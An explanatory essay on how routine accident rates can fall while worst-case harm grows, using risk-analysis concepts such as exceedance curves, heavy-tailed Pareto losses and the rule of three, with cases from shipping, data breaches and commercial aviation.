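# Falling accident rates and rising worst-case harm in technology, from aviation to AI

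## Accident rates and worst cases: what each one measures

An accident rate measures how often the use of a technology goes wrong. The worst case is the most harm that one event could do. In several industries the two may have moved in opposite directions, with ordinary use becoming safer while the largest possible loss grew. Possible examples are aviation, chemical plants, nuclear power, power grids, computing and artificial intelligence. Whether any of them fits the pattern depends on the evidence and, in large part, on how the pattern is defined.

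Merchant ship losses, for example, have fallen since the 1990s. The world fleet lost more than 200 ships a year in that decade, according to Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2025* (2025), an insurer's yearly survey of losses at sea. The next edition, *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026), reports an average of 111 losses a year from 2016 to 2020 and 70 a year from 2021 to 2025.

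Meanwhile, ships grew larger. In 1980 the Blue Nagoya, a 390-foot container ship, lost propulsion and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, causing minor damage. On March 26, 2024, the Dali, 984 feet long and ten times the size of the Blue Nagoya, lost power and hit the same bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six highway workers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates U.S. transport accidents, traced the first blackout to a single loose wire in *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025). Companies connected to the ship later agreed to pay the state of Maryland $2.25 billion, as the Baltimore station WCBM reported in *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026).

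### Four quantities

*Exposure* is the amount of use, measured in units such as flights, voyages, reactor-years or tasks given to an AI system. The *routine accident rate* is the number of accidents, deaths or failures per unit of exposure. Small events usually far outnumber large ones, so a rate that counts events mostly reflects the small ones. The *observed maximum* is the largest event so far. *Worst-case capacity* is the most harm that one event, however unlikely, could do given the energy, material, connections or abilities present.

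Before 2024, anyone judging the danger of a ship strike on the Key Bridge by past accidents had only the minor damage of 1980 to go on, which was far less than the harm a strike could cause. That potential harm had grown each time a larger class of ship began to use the harbor, without an accident to reveal the change. Even the 2024 collapse did much less harm than it could have. More than 34,000 vehicles a day used the bridge, by the NTSB's count, and the death toll stayed at six partly because pilots, dispatchers and the bridge authority stopped the traffic in time.

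Risk analysis has long made a similar distinction. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. It defines a hazard as the same list without the probabilities. Worst-case capacity is then the largest damage on the hazard list. Safeguards such as training and alarms lower the probabilities but may not reduce the largest damage. The paper's example of a hazard is the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but hardly risky in the liner Queen Elizabeth. The liner also exposes more than two thousand people to a single sinking, though the paper does not mention this.

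"However unlikely" needs some limit, since almost any disaster is conceivable with enough coincidences, and people set that limit in very different places. *Rating the Risks*, a study of how people judge hazards, compared lay estimates with the Reactor Safety Study, an American government assessment from the 1970s. The assessment estimated that the "maximum credible" nuclear accident, in the worst combination of weather and population density, would kill 3,300 people promptly. More than a quarter of the respondents in *Rating the Risks* gave answers that implied 100,000 deaths or more in a disastrous year. Some of that gap may arise because "prompt" deaths exclude later cancers. A figure for worst-case capacity means little unless its author states which scenarios and harms it includes.

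### How the denominator changes the trend

Whether an accident rate rises or falls can depend on its denominator. American road deaths rose 966%, from 4,200 in 1913 to 44,762 in 2023, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. Over the same period, deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell by 95%. Deaths per mile have fallen by 93% since 1923, the first year with an estimate of miles driven. The Council writes that safety has improved by all measures, but it calculates the 56% improvement in deaths per person from the peak year of 1937. The country had about 97 million people in 1913, so deaths per person have roughly tripled since then, from about 4 per 100,000 to 13.4.

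Even when every measure of accident risk falls, some fall more than others. Between 1975 and 2024, US road deaths fell by 44% per person and 64% per mile driven (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Fatality Facts 2024*, 2026). The per-mile rate fell further because Americans drove more miles per person.

Whether flying appears safer than driving depends on the denominator. British figures for 1990 to 2000 give 0.05 deaths per billion kilometers by air against 3.1 by car, which makes flying about sixty times safer. Per journey, flying is nearly three times more dangerous, at 117 deaths per billion journeys against 40. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts accidents per departure, on the grounds that accidents correlate better with departures than with hours flown or passenger-miles. The denominator also affects the trend. Boeing's totals give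 an average of about 2.0 flight hours per departure since 1959 and 2.4 in 2025. As flights lengthen, the accident rate per flight-hour falls even if each departure remains just as dangerous.

The choice of numerator also matters. In *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, Evans separately estimates, for British railways and roads, the rate of fatal accidents, the mean number of deaths in each, and the rate of deaths. The last is the product of the other two, so the accident rate can fall while the death rate rises. This happened in aviation in 2025. According to ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, fatal accidents per million departures fell by 60%, but deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78 because one crash killed 260 people.

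### The exceedance curve

An average doesn't show how large individual events were, so engineers also use exceedance curves, which show how often events of a given size or larger occur. When size is measured in deaths, thectrve is called an F-N curve, for frequency and number. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, written for the British safety regulator, uses these curves to compare rail, road and air accidents. Both axes are usually logarithmic, which lets one graph cover a wide range of scenarios, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains.

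Kaplan and Garrick order events by size and add up their likelihoods, starting with the largest. The table applies this method to a hypothetical industry in two periods with equal exposure.

| Deaths in the event | Early: events per year | Early: events per year of at least this size | Late: events per year | Late: events per year of at least this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 111.1 | 30 | 33.333 |
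| 10 | 10 | 11.1 | 3 | 3.333 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Every kind of accident that the early industry could have became 70% rarer. The left end of the curve, which gives the frequency of accidents of any size, dropped from about 111 a year to about 33. The right end, which gives the size of the worst possible accident, moved from 1,000 deaths to 10,000, and the late industry can expect an accident that large about once in 333 years. The two curves cross between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths. A safety report covering a typical decade would show only the drop in accident rates.

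Kaplan and Garrick call one end of the risk curve the "probability of any damage at all" and the other the "maximum possible damage". They insist that the risk is the whole curve. Its mean, "probability times consequence", would equate a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance, and they call a single number "not a big enough concept" to describe risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), a specialist in risk analysis, notes that people sometimes use "risk" for just the probability that a system fails in a given time, and sometimes for the full distribution of outcomes.

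The two ends also rest on different kinds of knowledge. Counting can establish the left end, but at the right end there may be nothing to count. There, Kaplan and Garrick have analysts use probability, by which they mean a numerical degree of belief, rather than frequency, the outcome of repeated trials. They also add a line to the list for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The one piece of evidence always available about these scenarios is that none has happened yet. How reassuring this is depends on how rare the events are. It can be very little comfort where the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but account for much of the total loss.

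### Three claims that often run together

The weak claim is that routine accident rates fell and worst-case capacity rose. Supporting it requires accident counts over time, a measure of exposure to divide them by, and estimates for at least two dates of the most harm one event could do. Those estimates can often come from physical facts, such as the tons of a toxic chemical in a tank or the mass of a ship, even if no disaster has happened. Shipping seems to fit the claim, with reservations. Allianz Commercial's figures count the ships lost each year, but a true rate would divide those losses by the number of ships or voyages. The 2024 figures also omit the Dali accident, which led to a $2.25 billion settlement, because the ship needed only about $18 million in repairs and was not a total loss.

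The weak claim does not imply the stronger claims that large events became more likely or that expected loss rose. In the invented industry, multiplying each accident size by its frequency and adding the results gives 400 expected deaths a year in the early period and 150 in the late one, even though capacity grew tenfold. For expected loss to stay level, the new 10,000-death accident would have to happen about once in 36 years instead of once in 333. At either rate, twenty or thirty years could easily pass without one. A claim about "large" events also needs a fixed threshold, because in the table events of 1,000 deaths or more became rarer while events of 10,000 became possible.

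The stronger claim therefore needs a long record of events above a set size, with exposure data, or else a model that estimates how often such events occur. The NTSB (2025) made a calculation of this kind for the Key Bridge. Using national guidance for bridge design, it found that the bridge was almost 30 times above the acceptable risk threshold for critical or essential bridges, and it recommended that the owners of 68 other bridges carry out an assessment. This is the right type of evidence, but it covers only one date. Showing that the danger grew would require the same calculation for the ships of 1977, when the bridge opened.

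The stronger, causal claim is that making routine use safer enlarged the worst case. Showing that accident rates fell while worst-case harm rose is not enough to establish this, however well both trends are measured. It would also take evidence of a mechanism (operators who trust their safety record build bigger, store more or connect more), evidence that safety improved before the worst case grew, and a comparison with places where routine safety did not improve. If capacity grew just as fast in those places, safety was probably not the cause.

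The claim looks doubtful for shipping, from the available evidence. Owners build large ships mainly because they reduce the cost of carrying each container, and would want to do so at any accident rate. Insurers and ports might have refused ships of the Dali's size if losses had stayed at 1990s levels, in which case safety allowed the growth but didn't drive it. The move to larger ships could also have caused both trends. If one large ship replaces ten small ones, there are fewer voyages and so fewer accidents, with more at stake in each, even if crews and engines are no safer.

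### Accidents and attacks

Accident statistics usually leave out attacks, in which someone intends the harm. Boeing excludes hostile action, including sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) excludes those and suicide. This makes sense because accident statistics exist largely to guide design, training and maintenance, which are mostly the wrong remedies for a bomb. Attacks also bear no steady relation to exposure. Other things equal, doubling the number of flights tends to double the number of tail strikes, but the number of hijackings depends on who wants to hijack a plane and what stops them.

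The excluded deaths can outnumber those counted. Boeing counts 1,282 deaths from 1959 to 2025 outside the airplane concerned, on the ground or in other aircraft. That total excludes the about 2,700 people on the ground killed by the hijackers of September 11, 2001.

The figures also depend on how each source treats borderline cases. Boeing counts 67 on-board deaths for 2025, leaving out the crash of Air India Flight 171 until investigators determine the cause. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 for the same year, and the trade publication FlightGlobal, which includes deliberate acts, counted 420. Some of the difference arises because the three sources cover different sets of aircraft.

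Worst-case capacity has to cover both accidents and attacks, because it depends on what is present and could do harm. A full fuel tank holds the same energy whether a spark or a saboteur ignites it. However, intent greatly affects the probability of harm. The worst accident in the Reactor Safety Study required the failure to coincide with the most unfavorable weather, which would rarely happen by chance, but an attacker can wait for that weather. Attackers can also strike several places at once or disable the safeguards first, and so cause levels of harm that accidents would almost never reach.

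They can also put far more at stake in a single event. During the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, about 1,150 cargo ships were in the Persian Gulf in mid-June. Allianz Commercial valued the ships and their cargo at about $125 billion. That is the most the owners could have lost there, and the actual damage was presumably much smaller, but a loose wire could not have endangered all of those ships at once.

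## Why falling accident counts say little about rare disasters

Suppose an industry has 100 small accidents a year that cost $1 million each, and one $10 billion disaster every ten years on average. Its expected loss is $1.1 billion a year, and the small accidents make up only $100 million of that. If better training prevents half of the small accidents, the accident count falls by about 50% and the expected loss by less than 5%. The average cost per accident nearly doubles, from about $11 million to $21 million, even though neither kind of accident has become more likely or more expensive.

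Total loss is the number of events times their average size, and an accident rate measures only the number. Insurers often model the total as a *compound Poisson process*. Events occur independently of each other at some average rate, each has a random size from the same distribution, and the year's loss is the sum of the sizes. The expected loss is then

E[loss] = rate × E[size]

where E stands for the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, apply this model to nuclear accidents. They get the yearly rate by multiplying accidents per reactor by the number of reactors, so a fleet that doubles while each reactor becomes twice as safe has as many accidents as before.

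Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, found that large hacks of American organizations come in clusters. The variance of their half-yearly counts was two to three and a half times the mean, while in a Poisson process the two are equal. Clustering doesn't change the expected loss, but it makes quiet periods more common, so a quiet period is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

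### The Pareto distribution

The formula needs a distribution of event sizes. A common choice for disasters is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event is larger than x is

P(size > x) = (u / x)^α

for any x above a minimum size u. The tail exponent α determines how quickly large events become rarer. If α is 2, events of at least ten times a given size are 100 times rarer. If α is 1 they are ten times rarer, and if α is 0.5 only about three times.

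How much the largest events add to expected loss depends on whether α is above or below 1. When α is exactly 1, every tenfold range of sizes contributes the same amount. This was roughly true of the invented industry whose worst accident grew from 1,000 deaths to 10,000. In its early period, accidents of each size contributed 100 expected deaths a year. When α is above 1, each range contributes less than the one below it, and very large events add little. When α is below 1, each range contributes more than the one below it, and without an upper limit on size, the mean is infinite.

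Any actual list of accidents has a finite average, of course. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains that an infinite mean shows up in practice as averages that vary enormously from one sample to the next, so that the average of past events is a poor guide to future ones. Something also limits every real event, such as the number of people within reach or the value of the property. This is where worst-case capacity enters the calculation, as a cap on event size. With a cap, the mean is finite:

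E[size] = α/(1 − α) × (cap^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − cap^(−α))

When α is well below 1 and the cap is far above the minimum, this grows roughly in proportion to cap^(1−α).

### Half the accidents, ten times the cap

A hypothetical industry has ten accidents a year, each costing between $1 million and $10 billion. Over several decades, safety work halves the number of accidents, while larger installations raise the maximum loss per accident to $100 billion. If the tail exponent stays the same, its value determines whether the expected annual loss rises or falls.

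| Tail exponent α | Average accident, before | Average accident, after | Expected loss per year, before | Expected loss per year, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $76 million | $217 million | $764 million | $1,083 million | +42% |
| 0.7 | $35 million | $71 million | $347 million | $357 million | +3% |
| 1 | $9.2 million | $11.5 million | $92 million | $58 million | −38% |
| 1.5 | $2.97 million | $2.99 million | $30 million | $15 million | −50% |

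With α = 0.55, close to Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's estimate for nuclear accidents since 1980, the average accident size grows roughly as cap^0.45, so a cap ten times higher multiplies it by about 2.8. If the number of accidents also halves, the expected loss rises by about 40%. With α = 1.5, the higher cap adds less than 1% to the average accident size, and halving the rate roughly halves the expected loss. The two changes cancel out when α is about 0.7. Weron and Simonsen's *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* puts the exponent for North American blackouts at about 1, so the same changes would reduce the expected loss from blackouts.

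People in the α = 0.55 industry would probably not notice the increase. All of it comes from accidents above the old $10 billion cap, which now happen about once in 44 years. About four decades in five have no such accident, and in those decades people would see half as many accidents as before and half the yearly loss, about $380 million on average.

Forecasts for heavy-tailed losses are lopsided for the same reason. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette predicted how many personal records hackers would steal from American organizations in the second half of 2018. Their median prediction was about 0.5 billion and their mean was about 1.6 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, so most half-years would fall well below the mean.

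Data breaches may also be a real case in which counts did not reflect growing losses. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied 619 breaches from January 2007 to April 2015, each of more than 50,000 records. The number per year was stable at about 76. In the best-fitting model, however, the largest possible breach had grown to about 200 million records, and α had fallen from 0.57 to 0.37, which means the tail had become heavier. Under that model, the average large breach in 2015 was twice as large as under a model with no trend. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest argued in 2016 that the tail had not become heavier. The 2019 paper, with newer data, found the trend in hacks but not in lost hardware or accidental disclosures.

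### What a disaster-free record can exclude

Often the disaster in question has never happened, so there are no past sizes to fit a distribution to. The *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed in 1983 for medical complications, still gives an upper limit on its probability. If an event hasn't occurred in n trials, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

If each trial has probability p of a disaster, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest disaster rate that would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of no disasters in n trials. For small p the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for n above about 30.

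For 1,000 system-years without a disaster, the bound is 3 in 1,000, or one disaster per 333 system-years. If the true rate were one in 200, the chance of a clean record would be only about 0.7%, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates for the equivalent case of 1,000 trials. The record is therefore good evidence against a rate that high. But the chance of a clean record is 14% at a rate of one in 500, 37% at one in 1,000, and 90% at one in 10,000, so the record can't exclude any of these rates. If the industry expanded to 10,000 systems, a rate of one in 500 would mean twenty disasters a year.

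People often conclude more from a record without disasters than it supports. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. By the same arithmetic, the Key Bridge's roughly 47 years of standing ruled out only collapse rates above about one in 16 years.

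Showing that a disaster is very rare takes a very long record. For example, showing that one happens less than once in 10,000 system-years takes 30,000 system-years without one. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) puts the whole history of nuclear power at only 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, and that history included several core-damage accidents.

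The bound is also higher than a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a single estimate. For 1,000 system-years without a disaster, that is one disaster per 2,500 system-years. They point out that an analyst who combines several upper bounds ends up more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends starting from what people already know about the system, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right when there is relevant evidence, such as component test results or a history of near misses. For a new technology, the estimate may depend mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions.

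All of this assumes that the trials are independent and equally risky, but system-years may be neither. If 1,000 systems share a flaw that only a rare condition would trigger, a year without that condition is closer to one trial than to 1,000. Years of running small installations may also provide little evidence about the larger ones that replaced them.

### Why the largest event keeps growing

The largest event on record never gets smaller, and it tends to grow as long as people keep using the technology. If two decades have the same number of events from the same distribution, the chance that the second decade's largest event exceeds the first's is one half. The chance rises to three quarters if the second decade has three times as many events, also from that distribution. These probabilities are the same for heavy and light tails, provided exact ties are negligible.

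The tail affects how far the record moves. In a Pareto distribution without a cap, the largest of N events is typically around N^(1/α) times the minimum size, because on average one event in N exceeds that size. Ten times as many events then raise the typical maximum about 5-fold if α is 1.5, and about 66-fold if α is 0.55. A cap eventually stops this growth, but exposure may have to increase greatly before the record gets near the cap.

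In heavy-tailed data, the largest event also tends to be much larger than the second largest. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the ratio between them is on the order of 2^(1/α), where α is the tail exponent, or about 1.6 for α = 1.5 and 3.5 for α = 0.55. A disaster more than three times as large as any before it can therefore result simply from running the same systems for longer.

### Estimating a tail from a few large events

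Because so much depends on α, the accuracy of its estimate matters. The usual estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln(size/threshold) across the n events larger than some threshold. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about α/√n.

With 20 large accidents and an estimated exponent of 0.55, the standard error is about 0.12, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. In the example above, where the rate halves and the cap rises tenfold, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of about 15% in expected loss to a rise of about 140%. Twenty disasters is a large sample for most industries. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated an exponent of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.19, from only the five largest nuclear accidents since 1980, and they warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty" in their forecasts of future disasters.

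Including smaller events reduces the sampling error, but records of small events are less complete, and small events may not follow the same distribution as large ones. Newman describes choosing the threshold as a sometimes imprecise judgment, and notes that the usual standard errors leave out any error from that choice or from assuming a power law. Records of larger breaches and accidents are also incomplete. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette had to leave out almost 40% of the breaches in the databases they combined because their sizes were unknown.

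Published estimates of the tail exponent have changed by more than their stated errors might suggest. For data breaches, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) reported an "exceptionally stable" tail with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The 2019 paper put the exponent for hacks at 0.3 to 0.4 after 2015. Some of that change may be real, but the later studies also used more data and selected events differently. For nuclear accidents, Sornette and colleagues estimated about 0.7 from 99 events, and the 2015 study estimated about 0.55 from a larger database. In the worked example, the expected loss barely changes with an exponent of 0.7 but rises by about 40% with 0.55.

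Different distributions can also fit the same events equally well. For hacks since 2014, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette could not statistically distinguish a capped Pareto distribution from a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Only the capped Pareto sets a maximum event size, so their predicted probabilities differ most for events larger than any in the data.

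The cap may be the hardest thing to estimate from past events. The 2015 breach study used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for extrapolating beyond the largest observation, to estimate a maximum of about 200 million records, and projected that this would grow by half within five years. In October 2017 Yahoo's parent company announced that a 2013 attack had compromised all 3 billion of Yahoo's user accounts, about fifteen times the estimated maximum (DW, *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack*, 2017). The study could not have included this breach because Yahoo had not yet disclosed it. But Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette had warned that their limit might not hold, partly because Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users. Counting the records in the largest databases would have given a better idea of the worst case than the 619 breaches did.

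## Aviation: learning from frequent accidents

Worst-case capacity is easier to estimate for an airliner than for a database, because the number of seats is known. Airlines also have a long record of falling accident rates. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which covers research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, reports that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk roughly halved each decade. These figures include deaths from deliberate attacks.

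Accidents of all kinds, most of them not fatal, became rarer too. Airlines had one accident per 268,703 flights in 2005 and one per 760,000 in 2025, according to *The Safety Paradox* (2026) by Mark Searle, IATA's director of safety. At the 2005 rate, the 38.7 million flights of 2025 would have had about 144 accidents, but IATA counted 51. The real improvement is probably somewhat larger, because inflation has brought milder damage into the count. IATA includes any aircraft that needs major repairs costing more than $1 million or 10% of its insured value, whichever is lower, and it has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 85 accidents for 2025, or 2.2 per million departures.

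### From crash to changed design

Much of this improvement came from investigating crashes. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the state where an airliner crashes must open an inquiry. Annex 13 to the treaty sets the procedure and gives a role to the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, as India's investigators told the country's Supreme Court (The Pioneer, *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready*, 2026). Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, then publish the causes and recommend changes. The changes that regulators and manufacturers adopt apply to every aircraft or crew with the same problem, including those of airlines that have never had a crash.

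*Improving Air Safety* (2001), by Clinton Oster, John Strong and Kurt Zorn in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes several accidents that led to safety changes. After a fire on an Air Canada DC-9 that landed in Cincinnati, airliners got smoke detectors and floor-level lighting. A Delta crash in Dallas changed how pilots train for wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. A US Air crash in New York changed de-icing procedures, and an Aloha Airlines 737 accident in Hawaii changed inspections for metal fatigue and corrosion.

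The remedy depends on which cause investigators emphasize. Suppose an engine fails at liftoff, the crew make a small mistake in responding, and the plane crashes. Investigators who look for the last chance to avoid the accident will recommend better pilot training, while those who look for the first thing that went wrong will recommend better engines. Oster, Strong and Zorn thought that American policy focused too much on the pilot.

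Some of the best evidence that such changes work comes from crashes in which pilots lose track of where they are and fly a working aircraft into the ground. After the United States required a fairly cheap device that warns of approaching terrain, these crashes almost disappeared there. They remained far more common in the rest of the world, where most countries had not required the device by 2001. Airports elsewhere also had poorer landing aids and more difficult terrain, so the device may not explain the whole gap.

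Learning of this kind removes frequent hazards first, whatever their severity. Imagine an airline system with 10 common hazards, each of which causes one accident per million flights, and 100 rare ones, each of which causes one per 100 million. Together they cause 11 accidents per million flights. If investigators permanently fix each hazard after its first accident, the expected rate after T million flights is

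rate = 10 × e^(−T) + e^(−T/100)

After 10 million flights, the rate has fallen 92%, to about 0.9 accidents per million flights. The common hazards are almost certainly gone, and about 90 of the rare ones remain. Another 10 million flights reduce the rate by only about 10%, even though the investigators are as good as before. A hazard that causes one accident per billion flights would have a 98% chance of remaining after 20 million flights, even if that accident could kill a thousand people.

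### A fault in every 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS, flight-control software installed on every 737 MAX, relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, which had grown to nearly 400 aircraft. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software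 to compare two sensors.

The 737 MAX had made fewer than a million flights by then, so it had at least one fatal accident per 500,000 flights. The world average from 2012 to 2016 was one per 3.5 million, by IATA's count. Decades of flights by older 737s gave little evidence about this risk because those aircraft didn't have MCAS.

The shared fault made crashes more frequent without making any one crash larger. Each crash required a separate sensor failure, and the first two came more than four months apart, so regulators could have grounded the fleet after the first.

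Interference with satellite navigation could affect many aircraft at once, since one transmitter can mislead every receiver in range. Reports of false GPS signals rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA. Aircraft carry other navigation systems, so a mass accident from this cause seems unlikely, but the harm would not be limited to one aircraft.

### When accidents become scarce

Accident reports were one of the main sources of safety improvements, but accidents are now so rare that many states seem to have lost the ability to investigate them properly. Searle calls this a "safety paradox". Only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the commitments that states made under the Chicago Convention. IATA has built a central database of safety recommendations, and amendments to Annex 13 will clarify that a state may hand an investigation to another state or a regional body.

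An incomplete report does more damage when the hazard is rare. In the imagined airline system, at today's traffic, a common hazard would cause another accident in about nine days, giving investigators another chance to find what the report missed. A rare hazard would take about two and a half years, on average, to cause another accident.

The 63% figure shows a serious gap, but it is weak evidence that the rarity of accidents caused it. African states completed 19% of their reports, the lowest share of any region, even though African airlines have the highest accident rate, at 9.37 per million flights over five years compared with 1.27 worldwide. A shortage of money and trained investigators seems a likelier explanation there. IATA also says that compliance is improving, which is hard to explain if states have lost the ability to investigate.

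Delays affect major inquiries too. Air India Flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people. The preliminary report found that both fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" seconds after takeoff. Seventeen months later, investigators had still not published a final report, according to *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC* (Mohanty, 2026). Until they establish why the switches moved, other airlines can't know whether to change their equipment, their procedures or something else.

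When accidents are scarce, investigators can study precursors, which are near misses in which some of the steps toward a disaster occur. Precursors are much more common than accidents, but their numbers are hard to interpret. On Norway's main railways, staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. In *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, Elvik and Voll (2014) suggest that hazards had increased, that staff had become better at noticing them, or that staff had become more willing to report them, but the data were not enough to decide among these explanations. They add that with about 500 incidents for every accident, people may start to skim the reports.

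Clear precursors do not prevent an accident if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data on repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there, but it did not analyze the data sufficiently or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* recounts an earlier near miss in which an airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing. A working group formed in response recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The NTSB later named the placement of that route as part of the probable cause of the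 collision.

In this case, the hazard had been identified and a remedy proposed, but the learning process failed at the last step, adopting the remedy. A near miss did not force the change, though a fatal crash might have done so years earlier. Even the eventual crash may not have been enough to force some changes. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, and some were still open six months after the final report, when its chairwoman issued a public statement about them (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

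### Is there a limit near one in ten million?

René Amalberti, a physician and psychologist who studies industrial safety, argued in 2001 that systems stop getting safer when they approach one disaster per ten million operations. He called such systems ultra-safe. In his view, the usual methods, such as more rules, incident reports and checks on staff, are necessary to keep a system at that level but can't make it safer.

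Oster, Strong and Zorn found that the accident rate of US jet airlines barely changed during the 1980s and 1990s, and they thought the industry had already dealt with the easiest causes. Worldwide, however, the risk of death per boarding then fell by about two thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, and it fell again after that. Barnett told MIT News that the chance of dying keeps dropping by about 7% a year, even though people might expect some irreducible level of risk.

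Whether this refutes Amalberti depends on what one counts. Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, by IATA's count, so the world has not reached his limit of one in ten million. But in the safer countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, a passenger's risk of death was about one in 80 million boardings from 2018 to 2022, eight times better than that limit. The comparison is inexact because many people survive fatal accidents, and the estimate has a wide margin of error because there were only seven such accidents in those five years.

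Amalberti's later history of aviation, *Safety tested by humans and organisations* (2023), describes accidents falling from 7 per million departures in 1972 to 1 per million in 2017. He credits a series of new approaches, starting with reliable engines in the 1960s, followed by teamwork in the cockpit, automation and finally management of the whole system, including maintenance and ground staff. This fits a weaker version of his argument, in which each method stops producing improvements and progress requires a new one. Such a plateau would be hard to distinguish from a true limit while it was happening.

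Accident rates this low are also hard to measure. At one fatal accident per ten million flights, the world would have about four a year, and chance alone would often make it two or six. By the rule of three, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would need 60 years without a fatal accident to show that it had reached Amalberti's limit. Norway's railways had the same problem. Two crashes caused 46 of the 81 deaths in train accidents there between 1962 and 2011, so the apparent risk in any decade depended mostly on whether one of those crashes fell within it. Elvik and Voll still found that accidents per train-kilometer fell by more than 80% over the full fifty years.

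### The most that one airliner could do

None of these rates reflects the size of the aircraft. IATA deliberately leaves size out of its "fatality risk", so a crash that kills everyone on a 20-seat turboprop counts the same as one that kills everyone on a jumbo jet.

Airliners grew much larger in the middle of the twentieth century. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 carried 21 passengers. The Boeing 707, in service from 1958, could carry about 180, and the Boeing 747, in service from 1970, could carry more than 500 in its densest layouts. Growth then slowed. The Airbus A380 entered service in 2007 with approval for up to 853 passengers, but most airlines installed around 500 seats. The densest layout in regular use, at Emirates, has 615.

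Airbus delivered the last A380 in 2021, and Boeing delivered the last 747 in 2023. Amalberti attributes the failure of very large aircraft partly to pressure to reduce emissions, which favored fuel-efficient twin-engine jets. Those jets could take over long ocean routes only because engines had become reliable enough. In this case, better safety helped reduce the number of people on each aircraft.

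The deadliest aviation accident came seven years after the 747 entered service. On March 27, 1977, two 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people, as the Lithuanian news site 15min's *Per kelias sekundes žuvo 583 žmonės* reports. One crew began takeoff without clearance while the other aircraft was still on the runway. The investigation led to stricter wording in radio messages and to training that encourages junior crew members to challenge the captain.

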